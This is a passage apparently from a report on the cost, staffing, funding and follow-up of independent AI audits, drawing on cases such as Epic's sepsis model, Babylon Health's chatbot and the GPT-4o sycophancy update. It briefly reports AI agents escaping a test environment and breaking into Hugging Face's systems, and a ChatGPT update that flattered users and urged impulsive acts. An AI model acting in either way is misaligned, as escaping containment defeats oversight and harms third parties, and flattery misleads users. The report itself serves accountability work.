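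Audits that examine an organisation need far more labour. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an audit of how the drug company AstraZeneca managed its AI projects. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work by the auditors and AstraZeneca's staff. At $150 an hour, that work would cost $300,000, yet the paper calls the audit "relatively light-touch". The auditors reviewed documents and interviewed people but ran no technical tests on any AI model.

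Bodkin and colleagues estimate that piloting their comprehension audits of AI companies' staff would take auditors about 1,000 hours over three months and the company's staff about 150 hours. These figures imply around 22 audits, each taking the auditors about 45 hours. Most of that would be preparation, since the meeting itself lasts only 90 minutes. At about $150 an hour, the auditors' time would cost about $150,000. Nobody has yet run the pilot, and the estimate leaves out the cost of giving auditors access to the company's systems.

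The AstraZeneca paper cites a 2021 estimate that certifying one system under the EU's AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or 10% to 14% of its development cost. Those percentages imply a development cost of only about €165,000. The estimate may be reasonable for a small hiring tool, but it's a poor guide to the cost of assessing a large general-purpose model.

Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of auditing the companies with the most capable models. An audit at the first of their four assurance levels might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. A second-level audit might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels, which need continuous access and specialised technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper gives these figures "with very high uncertainty", and nobody can check the highest ones against experience because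 audits at those levels don't exist yet.

The largest AI companies can probably afford several million dollars. Brundage and colleagues worry more about start-ups, which might abandon a product if they couldn't pay for even a basic audit. Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assurance, also warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller firms.

Even serious incidents don't always lead to a large investigation. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). At eight hours a day, that is 144 hours, compared with about 200 hours of expert time for writing, checking and grading in the doctor's budget. The investigators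 were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

### When more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor can make up for limited access by making more queries or using more computing power. They trained small programs to act as auditors, then varied each one's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see.

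Whether the auditing programs gained more from seeing a model's internal values or from extra queries and computing power depended on the task. In one experiment, the programs estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups of people, and extra queries and larger auditing programs helped more than seeing internal values. In another, they had to detect whether a developer had secretly swapped a model's answer for its answer to a different question, and access to internal values was decisive. When the programs looked for lies told by four large language models, seeing the first layer of internal values made a big difference, while more queries and computing power helped only modestly.

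These were simulations, and a better auditing method might need less of everything. But the first experiment is closest to the doctor's task, because both measure an average from a model's answers. If the developer won't open up the model, free queries and money towards grading may be more useful to the doctor anyway. An investigator who suspects the company of faking its answers shouldn't accept these in place of access to the model's internals.

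### What AI has made cheaper

AI has greatly reduced the cost of looking for mistakes in test questions. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 AI benchmarks for unclear instructions, missing tools and wrong reference answers. This cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark. Having three experts each spend 15 minutes on each task in a benchmark of that size would cost $56,250.

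The AI found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks overall and 41.5% of the medical ones. One art history question showed Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and was about the sort of building he painted it for. The answer key listed a royal palace, but the building was a convent in Florence.

Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly agreed with 91%, so an expert still has to read everything the AI flags. If it flagged a quarter of a 500-task benchmark, one expert spending 15 minutes on each of those tasks would cost about $4,700, more than ten times as much as the AI. That is still much less than checking every task by hand would cost, but no one would check the tasks that the AI had passed. The researchers also left out benchmarks that depend on subjective judgement, where experts' time is hardest to replace.

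AI can also run the tests. In a basic automated test by Ahlqvist and colleagues, one model played the user and probed another for bad behaviour over as many as 30 turns. Each test cost $0.80 to $1.50. A more realistic version, with extra drafts and revisions, cost $19 to $34. The paper's experiments cost about $200,000 in computing at list prices, excluding staff time. Earlier experiments that the paper doesn't report cost at least another $32,000.

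Much of that money went on judging the tests, which can be the largest expense even when models do it instead of people. In the part of the project that ran tests inside real programming assistants, producing the conversations cost $10,000 and having models judge their realism cost $33,200, partly because the team had the same conversations judged many times.

Cheaper tests may not make assessments cheaper. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some costs, but they also think auditors may need to spend more on computing as AI becomes more dangerous, which could cancel out the saving. People still have to negotiate access, question a company's staff, settle what counts as a right answer and defend the findings when the developer objects. For the doctor, AI mainly reduces the cost of producing variants, spotting badly written cases and doing a first round of grading.

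### Too few qualified assessors

More funding would not immediately produce more assessors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessments of the most advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK government's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. These organisations have probably grown since, but so has demand for their work.

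They also can't easily replace one another. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors who recruit from related fields could find enough suitable people to cover all the leading developers at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest.

The shortage can weaken a rule that requires outside assessment. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies need independent evaluators only if they can find qualified ones. In the US, a September 2026 accord between the White House and leading AI companies calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman would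 gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

The doctor's problem is milder because there are many cardiologists. But few of them have tested language models, and one who sees patients all day may not have time to grade 960 answers.

### Who pays

Charities and AI companies fund most organisations that assess advanced AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some projects receive support from both. Anthropic supplied most of the computing for the work by Ahlqvist and colleagues, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported several of the researchers. The paper discloses this support and that one of its senior authors works for Anthropic, whose models were among those tested.

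When a developer chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor has a reason to keep the developer happy, and may soften a finding or accept a scope that leaves out the weakest part of the product. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Charity funding removes only part of the pressure, because the developer still decides who gets access to its next model.

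Refusing a developer's help can also limit an assessment. One week into the test of the hiring tools, Humantic AI noticed the test and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and gave up possible access to the company's data and model. They also couldn't rule out that Humantic AI had changed its product after discovering the test.

Customers have a better reason to want the truth, since they have to use the product. But if 50 hospitals each commissioned the doctor's test, they would spend a total of $1.8 million on much the same work. Sharing one test would cost each hospital about $720, though a hospital can wait for the others to pay and then read the report. A shared test would also miss faults caused by one hospital's own settings.

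A government can fund assessments from taxes, as the UK does, or collect a levy from the whole industry and let a regulator choose the assessors. Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues like this idea because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But insurers have little reason to investigate harms that their policies exclude, and some have asked for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Some of the best evidence comes from a study of factory pollution.

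### The Gujarat pollution experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and it could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit report.

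Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

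- **Assignment:** the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, and the factory had to use them.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** an independent technical agency revisited a random 20% of the sites where auditors had taken readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning, and measured the same pollutants again.
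- **Incentives:** in the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the same agencies secretly back-checked a random sample of them for comparison. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably draw less attention than an obvious failure or a suspiciously clean result.

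Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories could now expect to be caught.

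Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that professional rules alone may not keep auditors honest when their clients choose and pay them. AI developers often choose and pay their assessors too, and they also control access to the systems. The experiment's 29% rate of false results may not apply to AI assessments, because no one has run a comparable experiment on AI assessors, and many assessors publish enough for others to check at least part of their work.

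Some of the reforms would be easy to copy. A second team could rerun a random 20% of the doctor's prompts within a few days and grade the answers without seeing the first grades. With two graders, this would cost about $2,900. A buyer can also look for suspiciously low prices. An auditor who charges $5,000 for a test with 960 answers, each graded twice by experts, probably hasn't paid experts to grade them.

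Assigning assessors at random would be harder. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to do it, but a specialist in biological risks can't replace an expert on deception, and some fields have only one or two suitable organisations. A central fund could still pay assessors without random assignment, and that would at least stop a developer from threatening to withhold the fee.

Back-checks also work less well for chatbots than for pollution, where two honest chemists sampling the same chimney should get similar readings, allowing for normal variation. Doctors may honestly disagree about how to grade the same answer, and the company may have updated the chatbot between their tests. An assessor whose pay depended on matching the second team might learn to give safe, conventional grades.

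A dishonest or timid AI assessor may mislead readers without falsifying anything. They can agree to test only chest pain, report accurately that the chatbot handles it well, and never mention jaw pain. Rerunning the same prompts would confirm every result. To catch the omission, the second team would need to be free to choose some of its own cases, and the fund would have to pay for writing them.

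The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close factories. Independent payment might make reports on AI more honest without making the products safer, if neither the developer nor its customers have to act on the findings.

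## Why services with known faults keep running

Even if the doctor's published results show that the chatbot misses heart attacks when patients don't mention chest pain, the developer may not fix the fault, and the hospitals that bought the chatbot may keep using it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because the people who could act may be unable to see the fault for themselves, or may lose more by acting than by waiting.

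A hospital warning system, a British symptom checker and an update to ChatGPT illustrate the main reasons. We know a lot about these cases because each caused a public row, so they show how the incentives work but not how often they keep a faulty service running. A company that quietly fixes a fault, or a hospital that cancels a contract after reading a bad report, seldom makes the news.

### The Epic sepsis model

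Many American hospitals keep patient records in software sold by Epic Systems. In 2018 the company added a program to predict sepsis. The program updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and a hospital can have it alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the sepsis prediction program before independent researchers published a test of it. For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), researchers at the University of Michigan examined the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

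The Michigan researchers used the area under the curve, or c-statistic, to measure how well the program's scores separated patients with sepsis from other patients. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases the program catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. Guessing gives an area of 0.5. The researchers found an area of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's information sheet.

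Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6, the program missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Doctors often noticed the sepsis without help. About 60% of the patients the program missed still got antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation. The program flagged only 183 sepsis patients who didn't get antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

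### What a hospital can see

Before buying such a program, a hospital has little to judge it by except the seller's claims. Healthcare Innovation reports that Michigan's own hospital had licensed the program, which Epic described as highly accurate, without any independent check of that claim. Epic told MedCity News (2021) that administrators could see the program's full formula and inputs, but a formula doesn't show how often the alerts will be right in a particular hospital.

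Another hospital's results may not reveal a fault either. Researchers compared the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient visits from 2020 to 2022. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the area under the curve in outside tests of the original model has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

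The program's quality is still hard to judge once it is in use. Nurses notice the false alarms, but a patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks like any other patient with sepsis. To find the missed cases, someone has to compare the program's scores with diagnoses over thousands of hospital stays.

Some correct alerts are also unhelpful because they arrive after the doctor has acted, yet they look like successes in the records. The original program used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so part of its apparent accuracy may have come from cases where a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients that raised this concern.

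If buyers can't tell an accurate program from an inaccurate one, accuracy does little to increase sales, and a developer has less reason to spend money on it. Epic also gave hospitals an incentive to adopt its predictive programs that apparently had nothing to do with accuracy. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting the programs.

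Epic replied that the scheme was voluntary, and that a hospital could qualify with another company's sepsis program or one it had written itself. But Epic's program was free and already part of the hospital's software, which probably made it the easiest choice.

### What counts as sepsis

A company can also dispute whether the outsiders have found a failure. Epic complained to MedCity News that the Michigan team hadn't allowed for the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the program. Epic also said, according to Healthcare Innovation, that the team had set the alert threshold low, which produces more false alarms.

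The objection about the threshold is weak, although hospitals do need to adjust such programs. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. It couldn't have changed the area under the curve of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions. When Epic developed the program, it counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and ignored scores produced after a doctor had acted. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given its definition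 of sepsis, but thought that definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

The choice of definition can make a large difference. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a newer version of Epic's program on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. They then compared the same scores with three established definitions:

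| Definition | Main use | Visits that count as sepsis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A seller could advertise any of these figures and a critic could quote a lower one, both honestly. A hospital can choose which figure to use by deciding what it wants the alerts to do. If it wants to hear about sepsis before its doctors suspect it, scores from after they suspect it shouldn't count. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, leaving out scores from after doctors had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures didn't change the area. Leaving out scores from after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

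### Replacing a tool that staff depend on

Epic released a new version of the program in 2022. It told *Becker's Hospital Review* ("Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm") that the work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study's publication therefore can't have prompted the work, though it may have made it more urgent. The new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients.

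The updated sepsis prediction model is clearly better than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, because the program isn't reliable for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

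Yet in August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, over 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, according to Epic, and another 95, which run 731 hospitals, had the new one. Organisations were moving to the new version. In May, Epic had reported 125 on the original and 78 on the new one, according to Dutta and colleagues.

The work involved probably explains part of the delay. Staff at Mass General Brigham had to match the program's inputs to their own records and train it on about 250,000 past visits. They then tested it for months before deciding whether to use it. Some hospitals told STAT that they had spent at least a year refining Epic's earlier program before patients benefited.

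Moving to another company's program may be harder still. Staff read test results and order treatment in Epic's software, so a rival program must pull data from that software and send alerts back to it. Singh argued that Epic's work deserved extra scrutiny because the company makes its own predictive programs and controls the platform on which others run.

A program is also harder to test once people depend on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions side by side with the alerts switched off, but the hospitals relied on those alerts to care for patients and couldn't go without them for a study.

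A review of 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive tools found that the sepsis program had an average area under the curve of 0.65. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of these studies had tested its first-generation programs, and that it already advised customers to check performance locally. Both points are fair, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first-generation sepsis program when the studies in the review ended, in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues also note that hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them locally.

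STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned the alerts off, while at others doctors learned to ignore them. The program would still have counted as in use at the hospitals where doctors ignored the alerts.

### Babylon Health and the doctor who tested its chatbot

Babylon Health, a British company, ran a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, then suggested possible causes and what to do next. Unlike ChatGPT, it relied mainly on the company's own map of links between symptoms and diseases, built from medical sources. From 2017, NHS patients could use it if they joined the company's online medical practice.

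Much like the doctor in our example, David Watkins, a cancer doctor at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, tested the chatbot by typing in the symptoms of invented patients. He posted videos of the results on Twitter under a pseudonym. One patient was a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had pain in the centre of his chest while resting. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and didn't warn that the pain might come from his heart, according to The BMJ's *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020).

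Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* describes another test in which Watkins gave the chatbot two cases that differed only in the patient's sex. Both patients were 59-year-old smokers with sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman. For the man, it also raised the possibility of serious heart problems and recommended going to the emergency room or calling an ambulance.

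Watkins revealed his identity at a debate in London in February 2020. Babylon responded with a press release that called him a "troll" and said he had posted over 6,000 misleading attacks. It said he had run about 2,400 tests and found fewer than 100 concerning, and that its staff had accepted 20 of these as "genuine errors" and fixed them. Watkins disputed the number of tests, saying he had done 800 to 900 complete run-throughs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for '2,400 Twitter troll tests'*.

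Twenty errors would be 0.8% of 2,400 tests, or about 2.4% of 850. Neither figure is a failure rate for real patients, because Watkins often chose symptoms that signal a serious illness and Babylon decided which errors were genuine. But by Babylon's account, a doctor with no inside access had found 20 real faults in a service patients were using.

Babylon said it had repeatedly invited Watkins to meet its doctors and test its AI, and that he had refused. Watkins told Pulse's *Babylon launches 'troll' attack on doctor who tested AI app* that he had asked for a meeting with the company and regulators in May 2018 and received no acknowledgement. Babylon also challenged him to publish all his tests, which was reasonable because a full record would show how he had chosen his cases and how many the chatbot had passed. But Babylon itself hadn't published a randomised trial on real patients.

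The NHS had also tested the chatbot before piloting it in its telephone advice service. When the NHS entered every serious incident reported in the pilot area, the chatbot gave appropriate advice each time. The NHS doesn't appear to have published further details, according to IE University's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test was.

As with sepsis, the two sides disagreed about what counted as a failure. Faults in Babylon's chatbot were very hard to prove because the company advertised it as a match for doctors but defended it as mere information. In 2018 Babylon's founder announced that the chatbot had scored 81% on a medical exam, compared with an average of 72% for doctors, according to Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023). Independent researchers wrote in *The Lancet* that Babylon's evidence didn't show convincingly that the chatbot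 could beat doctors in any realistic situation. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as 'troll'* (2020) reports that the company's press release about Watkins ended with a footnote saying that its tools "provide information only".

### Harm to people who aren't the customer

NHS organisations, not patients like the man with chest pain, commissioned Babylon's services, and the company promised to save money by filtering out people who didn't need a doctor. If the chatbot wrongly reassures a man having a heart attack, the NHS organisation may see only that one fewer person has asked for an appointment. The hospital that later treats him may never learn that he used the chatbot.

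Babylon said that people had used its AI millions of times and that no patient had reported harm. That is weak evidence of safety, because patients harmed by wrong advice may die before they can report it or may not realise that the advice was wrong.

Hospitals that use a sepsis program have more reason to care about its faults, because US federal agencies judge them partly on their sepsis rates. But Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* explains that nobody has to make a central report when faulty AI leads to poor patient care. So one hospital may never hear about harm at another.

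A regulator with the power to act can protect people whom the customer overlooks. Watkins first took his concerns to British regulators in 2017, including the MHRA, which oversees medicines and medical devices. The MHRA told The BMJ in 2020 that the chatbot was registered as a class I device, the category for low-risk products. By then, no regulator had taken action.

In December 2020, two senior MHRA officials wrote to Watkins that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share", according to HSJ's *Regulator reveals 'concerns' over Babylon's 'chatbot'* (2021). They added that several of the issues lay outside the agency's remit. *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) reported that planned new powers over such software would no longer come into force and that confidentiality rules prevented the officials from discussing any investigation. Babylon responded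 that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its products and had imposed no penalties.

A buyer had no easy way of knowing that the regulator's silence didn't mean it was satisfied. When someone asked for doctors' complaints about Babylon under freedom of information law, the agency refused. MHRA's *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021) explains that the law forbids the agency to release information about investigations or named manufacturers. The hospital trusts considering a contract with Babylon couldn't have obtained the complaints that way either.

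### Racing to grow, and Babylon's collapse

A developer that withdraws a product for repairs loses customers immediately, possibly to a competitor, while the harm from keeping it running may never become known. This gives developers a reason to launch early and repair later, especially while investors reward growth.

Babylon grew quickly, from 300 employees in early 2018 to about 1,500, and reached a value of more than $2 billion, according to Undark. MedCity News reports that dozens of other start-ups were also using AI to sort patients by symptoms. An account from the London School of Economics describes Babylon's strategy as "blitzscaling", which roughly means growing as fast as possible to capture a market before competitors do. While the MHRA was looking into how the company was run, Babylon was pitching for ever larger NHS contracts.

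The evidence for pressure from rivals is weaker than for the other incentives. These accounts show that Babylon was in a hurry, but none identifies a fault that it left unfixed because it feared a competitor.

Babylon went bankrupt in 2023, but the reported causes were mostly financial rather than faults in its chatbot. In 2021 the company joined the New York Stock Exchange by merging with a SPAC, a listed company that exists only to buy another business. The deal left Babylon $300 million short, and its share price later fell by more than 99%, according to Sifted.

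Babylon's revenue reached $1.1 billion in 2022. But its losses doubled to $63 million in the first quarter of 2023, and a rescue deal then fell through, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed*. Babylon owed its main lender $380.5 million. It sold its British online medical service for £500,000, according to HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023).

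The company had also lost its contract to serve Wolverhampton, a city of 300,000 people, eight years before it was due to end. Only 5,000 people had signed up. Doubts about safety may have put some people off, but none of these accounts cites the errors Watkins found as the cause of the collapse. Babylon kept attracting investors and winning contracts for years after he first reported them.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

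Users sometimes prefer a worse product. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

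OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making the kinds that score well more likely. For this update, it added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs down often points to a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

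OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off, but they were worried about its tone and style. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

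The company had to decide whether experts' vague unease should outweigh good numbers. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch. An A/B test that measures whether people like the answers can't show that the model has learned to please them at the expense of good advice. Benchmarks also didn't detect the extra errors made by models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. If the doctor reports missed heart attacks and the developer responds by citing high user ratings, the doctor should be wary, because a patient may well prefer to be told it's just a stomach bug.

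OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was far quicker than anything that happened with Epic or Babylon, but the fault was also easier to notice and fix. It showed up in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A fault that affects only rare messages, such as those from women with an aching jaw, would have been much less obvious. OpenAI also still had the old version and could restore it for everyone at once, whereas each hospital has to install and train a new sepsis program separately.

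OpenAI is the only source for what its testers said and how it made the decision. Its account is unflattering enough to be fairly credible, but outsiders can't check whether the warnings were as vague as the company says.

### Could a faulty service still be worth keeping?

A customer may keep a faulty service because the alternative seems worse. For example, the legal research tools in the Stanford study made things up less often than GPT-4, so a lawyer who would otherwise use a general chatbot might sensibly keep the legal tool.

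The Michigan figures are consistent with this possibility for sepsis. If a nurse spent ten minutes checking each of the 6,971 stays with an alert, the hospital would use a little over six hours of nursing time for each of the 183 sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Many hospitals might think that worthwhile if the alert led to earlier treatment. The study didn't measure whether it would have, and nurses who see seven false alarms for every real one may stop checking carefully.

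Epic has cited more direct evidence. Researchers in Colorado found that its original program was more accurate than the warning score their hospitals were using. A randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital, found that patients received antibiotics sooner when sepsis warnings went to pharmacists as well as to the staff treating them. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* covers the trial. The trial result is better evidence of benefit than any accuracy figure, though it depends on how staff used the warnings as well as on the program.

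Epic also said that Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, had cut sepsis deaths by 22% after introducing the program, although another report of Epic's response gave 4%. Both could be right if deaths fell from about 18% of sepsis patients to 14%, but neither report explains the figures or describes a comparison group. Without one, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the program rather than from other improvements in care.

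An imperfect score can help when a hospital organises a good response to it. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports a study of a different Epic program, which predicts when patients are about to get much worse. Hospitals in New Jersey sent its alerts straight to rapid response teams, and mortality fell by 18%. The program's average area under the curve in outside studies is 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

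This case is harder to make for Babylon, because better alternatives may have been available. In a small 2017 comparison of symptom checkers for *Wired UK*, Babylon's was the worst at identifying common illnesses. A fair test would also have compared it with what patients would otherwise have done, such as phoning the NHS advice line or waiting to see their own doctor. Babylon said in Undark that it was planning randomised trials.

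A hospital could find out whether a service is worth keeping by introducing it on randomly chosen wards first and comparing them with the rest. For a sepsis program, it would count deaths, delays in treatment and the staff time lost to false alarms. If patients do better on the wards with the program, the hospital has a good reason to keep it despite its faults.

Even a good result wouldn't rule out incentives as a reason, since a service can be better than nothing and still be worse than it should be. The original sepsis program might save lives compared with no program, but the organisations still using it in 2025 could have chosen Epic's new version, which did better at all four health systems that tested both. Some may have been preparing to switch, or may have adapted the original well to their own patients. For the rest, the cost of switching and a lack of local test results seem more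 likely explanations.

Researchers could test this by giving a random half of those organisations a free analysis of how both versions perform on their own patients. If the analysis makes no difference to how many switch, ignorance probably isn't why they keep the old version. Researchers could then offer some of the remaining organisations help installing the new version to find out how much the work of switching matters.

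## Getting faults fixed: reports, retests and legal duties

An outside assessor can't order a developer to repair anything. To get the chatbot fixed, the doctor needs a report that is hard to dismiss and that reaches people who can put pressure on the developer.

### What the report must state

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew on 25 earlier works to propose a standard list of what every report should disclose. It has six headings, and under each one the assessor should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of the work. The list can be a separate document or part of the main report. The doctor's might look like this:

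| Heading | Entry for the doctor's test |
|---|---|
| Who did the work | Three cardiologists and an emergency phone nurse. One cardiologist has advised a competitor and graded no answers. |
| What they tested | The public website, 2–13 March, version number as displayed, web search on. Adults in Britain with possible heart attack symptoms. Not tested: children, other languages, conversations of several messages. |
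| How they tested it | 60 cases in 16 versions each. Experts agreed on the right answers beforehand. Two graders marked each answer without seeing each other's grades, and a third settled disputes. |
| Access and resources | An ordinary account, with no inside information. About 200 hours of experts' time and $36,110. |
| Integrity | A heart charity paid. The doctor chose the chatbot, and the developer had no say in the method or the conclusions. |
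| Review and communication | A statistician outside the team checked the analysis. The developer saw a draft two weeks before publication. Corrections go to a named address. |

The report also needs an expiry condition under "what they tested". The doctor could write that the findings lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer announces a new model or the weekly rerun of 20 private cases shows a clear change.

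Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, and none stated when its findings would expire. Only seven specified what access or resources the testers had. Only three, all from AI developers, gave any information about how testers were selected or paid, or about conflicts of interest, and they mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison. None of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's institute scored any points for this information, though these organisations depend on a reputation for independence.

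These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report can get full marks for stating that nobody reviewed it and explaining why. A dishonest assessor could fill in the card with false statements, and completing it honestly takes time that a small team may not have. The card is still worth completing, because a reader who knows that the doctor tested only single messages won't assume the result applies to whole conversations.

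Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten specialists, who told them that policymakers have little time and read such reports for the overall picture. The same is probably true of a hospital manager. The doctor could open with one sentence giving the main failure, how often it occurred in the test and on what dates, and put the rest after it for people who want to check it.

### Telling the developer first

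Before publishing, the doctor should normally send the developer some of the failed prompts, with the chatbot's answers, the reference answers and the dates, and ask for a reply by a fixed day. The developer may spot a mistake in the test, and it gets a chance to fix the fault before more patients come across it. Contacting the developer first also avoids the complaint LexisNexis made after the Stanford study of legal research tools, that the researchers had never contacted it.

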